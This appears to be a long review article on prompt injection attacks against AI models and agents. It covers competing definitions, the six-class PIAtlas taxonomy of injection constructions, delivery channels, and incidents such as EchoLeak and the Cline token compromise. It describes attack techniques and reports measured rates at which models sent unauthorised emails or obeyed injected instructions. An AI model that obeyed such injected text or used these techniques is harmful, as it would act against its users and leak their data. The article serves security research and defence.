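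Willison quotes a programmer known as Glyph, who explains that fixes for older injection attacks work by correcting errors of syntax, but a prompt has no formal syntax to correct. Testing doesn't solve the problem either, because a developer who has tried thousands of phrases knows only how the current model responds to those phrases. Willison notes that the developer has to start testing again after upgrading to a new model. Trained detectors look for more than fixed phrases, but they still rely on some detectable sign in the text.

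### The author and the user's request

Often nothing in the text distinguishes an attack from a legitimate message. Suppose a colleague emails the recruiter to ask for the interview schedule and gives an address to send it to. If the recruiter tells an assistant program to do what the email asks, the program should follow the email's instruction and send the schedule.

Now suppose a stranger sends an email with exactly the same words, and the recruiter has asked only for a summary of the inbox. The assistant should report the request without acting on it, even if the colleague wrote the email, because the recruiter asked only for a summary. Chang and colleagues use similar examples, including a request for details of a company's stock market flotation that is normal from a colleague but suspicious from anyone else. They also note that an attacker may work inside the organisation, so a trusted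 sender does not make every request acceptable.

In a third case, the input contains no instruction. The recruiter asks the assistant to pay all travel claims that the head of department has approved. An employee submits a claim form with a false statement that the head approved it. The assistant relies on that statement and pays the claim, as the recruiter instructed. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) use a similar case to argue that "instructions hidden in data" is too narrow a description of the problem. They judge an action by whether it fits the norms of its setting: who sent the request, who receives the result, whose information is involved, what kind of information it is, and on what authority the agent acts. This framework, contextual integrity, comes from Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy.

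Other definitions divide the three cases differently. In *StruQ*, an attack succeeds when the response obeys a hidden instruction in the data. *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (2025) labels each part of the context as trusted or untrusted and treats every instruction from an untrusted part as malicious. In *SecPO*, Chen and colleagues assume that the agent already knows which parts to trust, and they count an email as trusted if the user knows the sender. They exclude cases where the agent must decide for itself which parts to trust, or where it should follow an instruction in the data because it matches the user's request.

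| Definition | Colleague's email, which the user wants carried out | Same words from a stranger | False approval on a claim form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, *StruQ* | An attack, if the application passes the email as data | An attack | Not an attack |
| *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* | An attack, if the application labels email as untrusted | An attack | Not an attack |
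| Chen and colleagues, *SecPO* | Legitimate if the application trusts the sender, otherwise excluded | An attack | Not an attack |
| Chang and colleagues | Legitimate | An attack | Not an attack, since it contains no instruction |
| Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian | Appropriate | Inappropriate | Inappropriate |

Every definition covers the stranger's case, but the first two would also make the assistant disobey its user in the colleague's case. This happens in practice. *PISanitizer* (2025) describes a tool that removes instructions from text before a model reads it, and reports a test on the AgentDojo agent tasks. In 11 of 13 cases, the text contained harmless instructions that the agent needed for its task. The tool greatly reduced successful attacks, but it could not distinguish which instructions the user wanted. The *SecPO* definition excludes such cases, which simplifies the research problem,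 but someone building an email assistant still has to handle them.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested whether injection detectors can recognise a false claim of authority from an email's text. They generated 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. One version claimed that someone had already authorised the assistant to reply, while the other made a neutral request. Two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's injection detector, scored AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59 at telling them apart, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The test was hard, because some of the neutral clauses also said that an automated reply would be fine, and Meta had not trained the detectors on this distinction. Still, the results show that a detector can miss a false claim of authority when the email contains no typical attack wording.

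An assistant built on Llama-3.3-70B then received the emails. When the user had asked only for a summary, the assistant should never have replied, but it replied to 49.8% of the neutral emails and 54.0% of those claiming authority. When the user had asked for replies, it replied to more than 97% of both kinds. The user's request affected the reply rate far more than the false claim of authority did, as it should. But the assistant wrongly replied to about half the emails even when they made no false claim, so many of these errors reflect poor judgement about what the user had permitted.

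A model can also treat permission for one request as permission for another in the same message. In a further test of 100 email threads, a colleague asked for an internal task that the user had authorised and for a message to an outside contact that the user had not approved. The two requests had the same author and form, and differed only in whether the user had approved them. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that outside messages needed approval, the rates fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two.

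### Instruction, persuasion and false information

An instruction tells the model what to do, persuasion gives it reasons, and false information gives it wrong facts to act on. Real text often mixes them. Most covering letters ask for an interview, and a recruiter expects the model to treat the request as a sign of interest. A candidate who invents a licence is lying to the employer, and the lie would also fool a human reader. The hidden sentence is different because it is addressed to the software and is meant to replace the recruiter's rules.

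Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tried to isolate persuasion by having one model write emails to get an assistant to reply without permission, using only arguments, such as the harm that a delay would cause. The rules barred it from inventing quotations or claiming that anyone had agreed. After repeated attempts, this worked on GPT-5.2 in 79.0% of scenarios but rarely on Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the attacking model kept breaking the rules, and some of the successful emails claimed that the user had agreed. The 79% therefore reflects both argument and false information, and the researchers treat this part of their work as qualitative.

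Some attacks need neither instructions nor arguments. In *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, Willison discusses an attack from August 2026 on a coding agent. The agent unpacked a downloaded archive and ran some code, which unexpectedly loaded a malicious file from the archive. A reader objected that the agent had never followed a malicious instruction from the website. Willison agreed that this was not a classic prompt injection and called it a "confused environment attack". Perfectly separating instructions from data would not have prevented it.

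False information also limits what any rule can achieve. Let p be the probability that the assistant pays when a form says the head of department has approved it. If the assistant cannot check this, true and false forms look identical to it, so p must be the same for both. It then pays a share p of the false forms and refuses a share 1 − p of the true ones. These two error rates always add up to 1, so making the assistant stricter lowers one and raises the other by the same amount. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove a general version of this result.

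The best choice of p depends on costs. If one claim in a hundred is false, paying every claim is cheaper than refusing every claim unless a false payment costs more than 99 times as much as a wrongful refusal. But fraudsters would soon notice a policy of paying every claim, and the share of false claims would rise. It is better to check claims, because if the assistant can consult a signed record or ask the head of department, the two situations no longer look the same and the proof does not apply. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that they have not shown that such indistinguishable cases will always exist. They plausibly expect these cases to become more common as agents work with less supervision, but the "always" in their title is still a prediction.

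### Three accounts of the problem

Researchers and companies disagree about what kind of problem prompt injection is, and their answers lead to different advice.

Willison originally compared prompt injection to SQL injection, treating both as confusions of code and data. Chen and colleagues make this case most fully in *StruQ*, starting with payphones. When a caller hung up, the phone signalled this with a 2,600 hertz tone on the same line that carried the voice. A hobbyist known as Captain Crunch realised that he could make free calls by playing this tone into the handset, which could be done with a toy whistle from a cereal box. Telephone companies eventually moved the signals to a separate channel, so callers could no longer imitate them with sound. For SQL injection and for attacks on web pages and command lines, the most robust solution was also to separate commands from data. Narisetty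 and colleagues likewise conclude from this history that structural separation succeeded where detecting attacks had failed.

On this view, developers should stop giving models instructions and data mixed together. *StruQ* proposes two separate inputs and a model trained to follow instructions from only one of them. This is well suited to the CV scorer, which can safely ignore every instruction in a CV because none should be there. But training only makes a model likely to observe the boundary between the inputs, whereas the telephone companies made their boundary physically impossible to cross.

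The account also fits general-purpose agents less well. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) puts the separation of instructions and data first among its proposed protections, but notes that agents often have to follow instructions they find while working, such as the description of a new tool. Web browsers face a similar problem when a page loads additional code, but a browser usually has a record of the address the code came from, while an agent may have no reliable record of where an instruction originated. The paper therefore calls for a deterministic mechanism, one that always gives the same answer in the same circumstances, to decide when following a new instruction is safe.

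David C considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it encourages developers to expect an equally complete fix. The NCSC post instead describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. For example, the candidate cannot open other applicants' files, but an assistant that reads the candidate's CV may be able to. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model will always be confusable because it makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions.

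This account usefully directs attention to what the attacker could gain. The same sentence can do far more harm in a program that can transfer money than in one that writes summaries. David C tells developers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use, and to limit the system's actions with ordinary software that does not depend on the model. One suggestion, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. David C also recommends logging failed tool calls, since attackers usually need several attempts, and avoiding language models altogether where the remaining risk is unacceptable. Narisetty and colleagues similarly call injection in agents an authorisation problem.

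OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) compares the attacks to social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving away information or access. Early attackers could simply write direct commands to AI agents into a Wikipedia article. OpenAI says that as models became better at resisting such commands, the most effective attacks began to resemble attempts to deceive human staff.

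OpenAI's main example is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email looked like a routine follow-up to a meeting about a company restructuring, with a list of ordinary tasks. It also claimed that the recipient's assistant had full authorisation to retrieve an employee's details, and told the assistant to submit them to a supposed compliance system. The attack worked in 50% of tests (OpenAI doesn't give the number of tests) when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source that might contain information about a new employee process. This broad request gave the model a reason to follow up what the email said.

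OpenAI concludes that filtering such a message amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. The email's false authorisation supports that conclusion, but the email also explicitly instructed the assistant. A model that never took instructions from emails would have resisted it, so the example does not refute the code-and-data account. The claim form supports OpenAI's view better because it contains only a lie.

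OpenAI bases its advice on how businesses manage their staff. A customer-service worker who can issue refunds will sometimes believe a false story, so the employer sets rules and also uses software that caps refunds and flags suspicious emails, which limits the damage from one mistake. OpenAI recommends giving an agent the controls a human would have in the same position. In particular, the agent should not send out sensitive information silently. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a person, though not always at an acceptable cost. The comparison is imperfect because a model without a memory of earlier attempts won't become suspicious, as a worker would, when it receives the same story for the hundredth time.

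David C and OpenAI start from different points but give much the same practical advice, which is to expect some attacks to succeed and limit what they can do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reaches a similar position starting from the distinction between code and data, and Willison now also prefers fixed limits on what an agent can access over AI-based filters. The main disagreement is about the model. *StruQ* and *SecPO* try to make it follow the right instructions, while David C warns against relying on any product that claims to stop injection.

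The recommendations would affect the recruiter's cases differently. Strict separation stops the stranger's request but also blocks the colleague's. Reducing the assistant's privileges while it reads the stranger's email keeps it from sending out the schedule, if the software can identify the sender. A spending limit caps the loss from the false travel claim, but only checking with the head of department reveals that the claim is false.

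Limiting what a model can do helps least with the original CV scorer. It has no tools to misuse. It can only recommend an interview, and the CV is supposed to influence that choice. The recruiter can keep the final decision, but the recommendation will be sound only if the model disregards the candidate's injected sentence.

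## What kinds of injection technique have been studied?

A candidate who wants the recruiter's model to recommend an interview could add a sentence to the CV that gives a direct order, looks like a notice from the recruiter's software, or claims that a senior manager has already agreed. Researchers have given such variants dozens of overlapping names. Damianakis and Psounis organise them in a taxonomy called PIAtlas, which keeps the attacker's request fixed and groups them by which other part of the injected text differs. They use the term "construction" for the way the text is built.

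The taxonomy classifies an injection by how its text is built, not by what the attacker wants, how the text reaches the model or how the attacker found the wording. A bare order to approve someone therefore belongs to the same class in a CV as in an email. Printing the order in white on a white page doesn't change its class either, because the model still receives ordinary words.

### Six parts of an injected text

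Damianakis and Psounis break a model's handling of an instruction into six decisions to find the parts of an injection that can vary. The model reads the text, attributes it to a source, ranks it against the instructions it already has, weighs the reasons for complying, judges the request within a situation, and chooses the form of its response. Each decision depends on a different part of the text, and each part defines one class of technique. This is a simplified description of behaviour and does not imply that a model has a separate component for each decision.

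| Class | Part of the text that changes | What the CV might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | An order to approve the candidate |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | The order, formatted like part of the recruiter's system |
| Obfuscation | Legibility | The order, in a form that a filter does not recognise |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | The order, with a claim that a manager has agreed |
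| Scenario framing | The situation | The order, with a claim that the screening is only an exercise |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | The order, with limits on how the model may answer |

The dates of first documentation below are approximate, since people may have used some techniques before anyone wrote about them.

Every injection contains a request, so nearly all of them involve instruction manipulation. The attacker may give a plain order, tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions, or present the request as another step in the user's task. These methods exploit instruction tuning and the model's weak separation of instructions from data. This class is the oldest on record, since it includes the attacks Preamble reported in May 2022 and the translation examples Willison publicised that September. Developers counter it by training models to follow an instruction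 hierarchy, which ranks whose instructions take priority. They can also monitor a model's activations for signs that it has drifted from the user's task.

In structural spoofing, the text copies the format of a more trusted part of the conversation, such as a role tag, a tool result or an earlier turn. Models learn from training conversations to give text in that format the authority that normally goes with it. An early example is Brian Mastenbrook's passage from 2022, which appeared to finish one translation and begin another. The attack prompts that Perez and Ribeiro published that November also used separators to falsely suggest that a new section had begun. Defences against structural spoofing separate sources by structure, either by marking off untrusted text or, as in *StruQ*, by giving it a separate input.

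Obfuscation changes the form of an instruction but keeps its meaning. It exploits a difference in reading ability, because filters and safety training deal mostly with plain text in familiar languages, while the model can also read text that someone has encoded, translated or reworded. Daniel Kang and colleagues described the idea in 2023, adapting it from older attacks on computer programs. One defence is to convert text to a plain form before checking it. Another is to reject text with a high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds it. For a text of n tokens t_1 to t_n,

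perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ_i log P(t_i given the tokens before it) )

Scrambled characters usually have high perplexity, but a fluent translation or paraphrase of an injection may score no higher than a CV with no injection. A perplexity filter therefore catches only some of the injections disguised in these ways.

Social engineering gives the model a reason to comply, such as a claim of authority, an emergency or an appeal for sympathy. Models learn from human writing how people respond to such pressure, and further training makes them helpful. Some injections used social engineering in 2023, and in 2024 Yi Zeng and colleagues listed forty persuasion techniques from social science and tested them as jailbreaks. Developers can train models to resist persuasion, and they can also have the application check a claim of authority outside the prompt. In the travel claim example from the previous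 section, the application would ask the head of department.

A claim of authority may work better than imitating a format. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested injections in long documents and compared messages that claimed to come from a trusted person with five simpler attacks. When Llama-3.2-3B screened CVs, claimed authority succeeded 98% of the time and the simpler attacks 93% to 96%, a difference too small to matter with only 100 documents in each synthetic test set. When the same model summarised emails, however, claimed authority succeeded 83% of the time and the simpler attacks 39% to 48%. The advantage may not come from authority alone, because the message in the printed example, which concerns a paper under review, also praises the paper and appeals to consistency with an earlier decision. The reported results are for small models, of about 3 to 8 billion parameters.

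Scenario framing changes the situation in which the model judges a request. The text may give the model a new identity, place the task in a story or a game, or claim that the model is running in a special mode. This can work because developers train a model to behave as an assistant in ordinary circumstances, and how cautious it is and which instructions it follows depend partly on those circumstances. Models are also good at role play, and Willison's documentation chatbot, for example, answered as a gerbil. Kang and colleagues described the technique in 2023 as "virtualization", and much of the later work on it concerns jailbreaks. Developers can defend against it by training models to behave the same way in every frame and by limiting the personas they may adopt.

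The last class, output coercion, uses text that sets hard limits on the response, such as a required opening, a required format or a ban on refusing. It exploits the response formats that models learn in training and the influence of an answer's opening words on the rest. Some of the attack prompts that Perez and Ribeiro published in 2022 dictated the layout of the answer, and in 2023 Alexander Wei and colleagues described required openings and bans on refusing in a study of jailbreaks. Defences include classifiers that check the output, limits on who may write the start of a model's reply, and checks that the answer fits a fixed format, such as the recruiter's rule that it must be "reject" or "interview".

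### Where one class ends and another begins

Damianakis and Psounis assign classes to pieces of text, each the shortest stretch of words that changes a part. A single attack can contain several pieces, so one CV may fall into two or three classes. An annotator first decodes any unreadable text, then checks for the other classes, and assigns instruction manipulation last. Text that fits no other class is labelled only as instruction manipulation.

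Most of the boundary rules depend on how the text tries to steer the model. A CV that claims a manager's authority in ordinary prose is using social engineering, but if it makes the same claim through an imitation role tag, it is using structural spoofing. Citing a real-world purpose counts as giving the model a reason to comply, while setting up a fictional world counts as placing it in a situation. Arguing that the model ought not to refuse is social engineering, but forbidding a refusal without argument is output coercion. Annotators can apply these rules to the words alone, without guessing the attacker's intent.

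Some techniques that seem new fit an existing class. For example, an attacker who builds up to a request over several messages may be using the model's earlier agreement as a reason to continue. Damianakis and Psounis count this as social engineering and treat the number of messages as a matter of delivery. They treat images and speech in the same way if these contain readable instructions. Their taxonomy does not cover altered images that influence a model without containing any instruction.

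### Building and checking the taxonomy

Damianakis and Psounis derived the six classes by reasoning about how models are trained and prompted, guided by attacks from the literature. They then collected attack texts to see whether the classes worked in practice. They took 868,374 records from 20 public datasets and had 444,498 distinct texts after removing exact duplicates.

A password-guessing game and its variant supplied about half of the collection, and two competitions supplied most of the rest, for a combined share of 94%. Many of these texts are failed attacks, and some are not attacks. The researchers therefore labelled a smaller set of 8,663 templates, which are attack texts with the specific request replaced by a placeholder where they could separate it. Of these, 4,663 came from thirteen standard test sets (benchmarks). The other 4,000 were a random sample from LLMail-Inject, a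 competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant that had several defences.

A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, assigned the labels and had to quote the words that justified each one. To check its work, Damianakis labelled 300 of the texts without seeing the model's answers or the source of each text. The model assigned 800 class labels and Damianakis 776, of which 767 were the same. The agreement score, called micro-F1, is twice the number of shared labels divided by the total number that both assigned:

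2 × 767 / (800 + 776) = 0.97

The agreement score is still about 0.96 without the instruction manipulation class, which includes nearly every text and so could have inflated the score. For the 34 narrower techniques within the classes, the score was 0.92, though the model and Damianakis chose exactly the same set of techniques for only 56% of texts.

These figures show that a model can apply the rules much as one of their authors does, but no second person labelled the texts, so we can't tell whether other people would apply the rules the same way. The model also tended to use the obfuscation and social engineering labels too often. It found social engineering in 66.6% of texts in the competition sample, and a correction based on the human labels lowers this to 59.3%.

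Another check grouped the benchmark templates without using labels. A text encoder, instructed to represent rhetorical strategy and ignore topic, converted each template into a list of numbers, and an algorithm sorted the templates into 33 groups. The groups' agreement with the technique labels scored 0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Grouping the templates by benchmark scored 0.40. However, two templates from different benchmarks with identical techniques landed in the same group only 0.2% of the time, compared with 4.8% for random pairs. The groups therefore depended heavily on each benchmark's typical wording. The check also concerned detailed combinations of techniques, so it provides little evidence about whether six is the right number of classes.

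Damianakis and Psounis compared PIAtlas with 44 earlier schemes containing 1,488 categories. They matched 779 categories to at least one of their six classes and found that the other 709 described something other than how an injection is constructed, such as the attacker's goal. No category required a seventh class. This is useful evidence of coverage, but the test was lenient because they did the matching themselves, could set a category aside as irrelevant to construction, and could list several possible classes for it. For instance, one jailbreak study's category of "attention shifting" could belong to any of four classes.

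### How common each class is

The share of texts in each class depends strongly on where the texts come from. Of the 4,663 benchmark templates, 2,000 come from Agent Security Bench, which combines five basic wordings with the names of 400 tools. The third column below excludes these 2,000 templates and is calculated from the published counts.

| Class | All benchmarks | Without Agent Security Bench | LLMail-Inject competition |
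|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | 35% | 32% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | 5% | 9% | 69% |
| Social engineering | 29% | 52% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | 14% | 24% | 4% |
| Output coercion | 8% | 15% | 12% |

Removing that one benchmark raises the share of social engineering from 29% to about 52%. The first figure is lower mostly because one research group chose to produce many variants of a few texts. The difference doesn't reflect any change in what attackers do.

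Damianakis and Psounis conclude that most attacks draw on few classes. This holds for the benchmarks in the labelled set but not for its one competition. Among the benchmark templates, 38% use a single class and 77% use one or two, though the share using one or two falls to about 59% without Agent Security Bench. In the competition, only 23% of texts use one or two classes, and most combine three or more. The contestants were adaptive attackers, who could revise a text after seeing how the defended assistant responded, whereas researchers usually write benchmark texts in advance.

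The competition column mainly records what people tried, rather than what works against defences. Only 1.4% of the distinct texts submitted to LLMail-Inject achieved their objective. The sample also overrepresents texts that got the assistant to attempt an email. Still, the comparison suggests that benchmarks underrepresent some constructions that determined attackers use.

A class's frequency also doesn't measure its danger. Damianakis and Psounis examined thirteen publicly disclosed incidents from 2024 to 2026, and none involved more than three classes. Obfuscation, which was common in the competition, appeared in the main version of only one incident. In two incidents, both involving AI web browsers, the injected text was just a plain instruction. Many of the thirteen were serious because of how the text reached the model or what the model could do afterwards. Thirteen incidents are too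 few to rank the classes, and the same construction may succeed on one model and fail on another.

### Earlier ways of sorting attacks

In 2022, Perez and Ribeiro divided prompt injection by the attacker's goal, into goal hijacking and prompt leaking. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) still presented these as the two main groups. This division shows a developer what is at stake but not how the text works, because an attacker can keep the same construction and change only the request. Perez and Ribeiro also assembled their attack prompts from interchangeable parts, including instructions and separators, which was a first step towards sorting attacks by construction.

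A much longer list came from a public competition in 2023. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes the competition, in which more than 2,800 people submitted over 600,000 prompts against three models. Each challenge gave the model an ordinary task, such as translation, and contestants had to make it print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key. The organisers listed the techniques in earlier papers, merged duplicates and added new ones from the competition. Their final list has 29 techniques and shows which ones are kinds or parts of others.

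Some of the 29 techniques overlap. Telling a model to ignore its instructions, for example, is also an instance of a broader technique on the list, giving two or more instructions at once. The list has no class for social engineering, although Schulhoff and colleagues did study polite wording and found that "please" was significantly less common in successful prompts. They used GPT-4 to sort 1,000 prompts, and its labels matched their own only about 75% of the time. The paper is also inconsistent about which technique was most common, apart from simple and compound instructions. In the text it is telling the model to ignore its context, but in a figure caption it is continuing the context.

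Mechanisms can be hard to separate, as one technique from the competition shows. ChatGPT often printed the required phrase and then kept writing, which did not count as a success, so contestants added enough text to the input to leave room for only a very short answer. Damianakis and Psounis class this padding as obfuscation because of how the text looks. But the padding worked by limiting the length of the response, which seems closer to output coercion.

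Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, took a more mathematical approach. The user's task, which they call the target task, consists of an instruction s_t and data d_t. The attacker's task, the injected task, has its own instruction s_e and data d_e. An attack is a function A that combines these into compromised data:

d′ = A(d_t, s_e, d_e)

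The application then gives the model the joined text s_t + d′. In the recruiter's case, s_t is the question of whether the candidate is suitable, d_t is the honest CV, s_e is the attacker's instruction to give a certain answer, and d_e is that answer. The attack succeeds if the model carries out the injected task instead of the target task.

The simplest attack places the attacker's task after the legitimate data. Three others each add one device, such as a false sign that the first task is complete, and a fifth combines all three. Averaged over 49 pairs of tasks, GPT-4's score on the attacker's task was 0.62 with the simplest attack and between 0.65 and 0.70 with one added device. Most of the effect therefore came from the request itself. As in the test by Zverev and colleagues, the researchers put the data in the user's message, which helped the attacks.

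This framework is very general because A can be any way of altering the data, so it doesn't show how one attack differs from another. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the five versions that Liu and colleagues tested cover only instruction manipulation and structural spoofing. Only 8 of the 29 schemes in Damianakis and Psounis's main comparison make structural spoofing a category.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) sorts attacks by eight stages in the life of a system, from collecting training data to maintenance. It does not treat the names of attacks as exclusive categories, because a real attack may combine several. This scheme helps a developer decide where in a system to put a defence, whereas PIAtlas helps a tester see which constructions a set of attacks leaves out.

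### Strings found by a machine

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) sorts 37 papers on attacks by how the injected text was produced. Some texts are heuristic, meaning they follow a strategy someone devised. Others come from automated optimisation, in which a program tries many versions of a text and keeps those that bring the model's output closer to what the attacker wants.

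The program usually measures this with a loss. If C is the context, x the injected text and r* the response the attacker wants, a common choice is

L(x) = −log P(r* given C with x inserted)

A lower loss means that the desired response is more probable. The program therefore approximates the search in the formal definition of prompt injection, which was for the text most likely to succeed, but it targets one particular response. Many such programs use gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would affect the loss. Calculating gradients normally requires access to the model's parameters. The texts these programs find are often strings of characters that mean nothing to a person.

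Damianakis and Psounis argue that optimisation is a way of searching for a text rather than constructing one. A string has the same effect on a model whether a program found it or a person typed it. A program can search for persuasive sentences, so the result need not be gibberish. An annotator can classify the result by its wording, like any other text.

How a text was found still matters for other reasons. A company that keeps its model's parameters private makes gradient-based search harder, and a defence that stops handwritten attacks may fail against a program that repeatedly generates and tests new attacks. Surveys of threats often separate heuristic attacks from optimised ones because of these differences in the attacker's resources and persistence.

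Meaningless strings don't fit neatly into PIAtlas. Damianakis and Psounis usually class them as obfuscation, which they define as changing a text's form while keeping its meaning. But unlike a translated order, a random-looking string added to an order has no meaning to keep. Damianakis and Psounis point out that one well-known optimiser looks for strings that make the model begin its response by agreeing, so its results also involve output coercion. Output coercion describes the string's effect but not which feature of the string the model responds to, and that feature could fall outside all six parts of PIAtlas.

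### Why six classes?

Damianakis and Psounis call the six classes a heuristic approximation and do not claim to have proved the list complete. They argue for six because the six parts seem to cover everything an attacker can vary, and each can change independently. Fewer classes would require them to merge parts that attackers change separately. They accept that other numbers are possible and say that merging social engineering with scenario framing "would still make sense", although the merged class would no longer distinguish a reason to comply from a changed situation.

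They also explain when they would change the list. They would add a class only if it works through a part of the text that no existing class covers and is not just a technique within an existing class. It would also need to appear in at least three independent public sources or incidents and have its own defence. They would merge two classes if models turn out to read the parts of the text those classes use in a single decision.

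This last condition might apply to structural spoofing and part of social engineering, since models in the role confusion experiments judged who was speaking partly by the style of the text. An imitation tag and a prose claim to be the user may therefore both work by making the model treat the text as the user's. PIAtlas puts them in different classes because they look different on the page. To find out whether the model also treats them differently, researchers would have to measure its internal states while it reads each kind of attack.

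## How does injected text reach a model?

The hidden sentence reaches the recruiter's model because the application reads CVs and anyone can send one in. The candidate could also put the same words in an email or on a personal website, where they would reach any model that read those. Damianakis and Psounis call how the text reaches the model the attack's "delivery" and treat it separately from the wording.

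An injection does harm only if its text reaches the model's context, the model complies, and the application lets the resulting action take effect. The probability of harm is therefore

P(harm) = P(reach) × P(comply given reach) × P(effect given reach and compliance)

The choice of channel mostly affects the first factor, and wording mostly affects the second. Finding an injection on a web page shows that someone attempted an attack, but not that it worked.

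### Who writes the text and who sees it

Applications differ, but this is the usual position for each channel.

| Channel | Who can write to it | Would the user see the text? |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | The user, and anyone whose text the user pastes in | Yes, though the user may not read a long pasted passage |
| Web pages | The site's operator, and people who post listings or comments | Often not, because a page can contain text that browsers don't display |
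| Email | Anyone who has the address | Only on opening the email, and not if the sender has hidden the text |
| Shared documents | The author and anyone with permission to edit | Only if the text is visible and the user reads that far |
| Code repositories | The maintainers and, on public projects, anyone who reports a problem or proposes a change | Yes if they look, but an agent may read it first |
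| Tool results | Whoever runs the tool, and whoever supplied the data it returns | Usually not, if the application shows only the final answer |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's developer | Rarely, because the application loads them in the background |
| Stored memory | The assistant, which may draw on anything it has read | Only if the user inspects the saved notes |
| Images and audio | Whoever made the file | Not always, since words can be too faint to notice |
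| Messages between agents | Other agents and, indirectly, the authors of whatever those agents have read | Rarely |

Tool descriptions tell the model what each tool does and how to call it. In the vendors' rankings that Damianakis and Psounis summarise, descriptions written by the application's developer have more authority than the user. Descriptions from outside suppliers, which many applications also load through the Model Context Protocol (a standard for connecting models to tools), have no authority. Both kinds can look the same in the context, so the application must track who supplied each one.

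An assistant that saves notes for later conversations may save a sentence from a malicious page and read it again long after the user has closed the page. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* (August 2026) reports that the security company Varonis combined this kind of memory poisoning with malicious links to make Copilot leak sensitive data. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

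Injected text can also move between channels. An agent that reads a malicious page may repeat the text in a message to a second agent, which then receives it from an agent it works with rather than from an unknown web page. Håkon Måløy's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (En Klype Salt, 2026), a blog post about flaws in Copilot for Word, compares an attack through documents to a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself.

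People and models often receive different versions of the same page. Before sending a page, a web server sends HTTP headers, short fields of technical information that browsers use but don't display. Andrews (2026) points out in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* that an agent's tools may pass these headers to the model, so whether an injection in a header reaches the model depends on the tool. Andrews put test instructions in headers and gave three Claude models everyday tasks, such as checking that a site was working. The models encountered the instructions and ignored them by default, but they obeyed in 7 of 9 runs when the user's prompt told them to follow the site's directions.

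### From demonstrations to incidents

Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in a 2023 paper, which Andrews credits with the term. Since then, applications that once only answered questions have begun to read their users' mail, run code and make payments, so a successful injection can have larger effects. Damianakis and Psounis present tool descriptions, persistent memory and messages between agents as newer channels for familiar kinds of wording. *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports real malicious websites that try to get scams approved or to trigger payments. It notes that earlier work consisted mainly of demonstrations and that real cases were mostly minor.

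The best-known flaw in a widely used product is EchoLeak, which affected Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers questions by searching the user's emails and files and adding relevant passages to the model's context. An outsider's email could therefore appear beside confidential material, and instructions in the email could direct the model to that material. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives the account of Aim Labs, which discovered the flaw, and calls the cause an "LLM Scope Violation". The researchers said in TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data.

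"Zero-click" means that the victim didn't have to open a link or an attachment. According to *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the flaw, the attack got past Microsoft's injection filter and restrictions meant to stop Copilot's answers from sending data outside, so an outsider could have stolen data. Microsoft listed the flaw as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10, and fixed it before Aim Labs published. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it in the wild and that customers needed to do nothing, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

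Cline, an AI coding tool, had a bot that used a language model to sort the issues people filed in its public code repository. On 9 February 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan disclosed that an injection could make this bot act against the project. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that the attack also relied on weaknesses in the project's automated build system and in how it handled credentials. Eight days later, according to Snyk, an unknown person exploited the same flaw.

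Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) confirms the result. Someone used a compromised publishing token, a credential for releasing software, to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. The only change from the previous release was that it also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. Within about eight hours, Cline had published a corrected version and revoked the token. Cline stresses that OpenClaw is a legitimate project and that the release contained no malicious code. But developers who updated during those hours received software they had not asked for, and the same access could have been used to distribute malicious code.

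Cline confirmed the unauthorised release and the compromised token, but it was Snyk that linked them to Khan's disclosure. If Snyk is right, text that a member of the public could write helped cause a change on other people's computers. The injection could do this only because of other weaknesses, which ordinary security measures address.

### How common are injections on the web?

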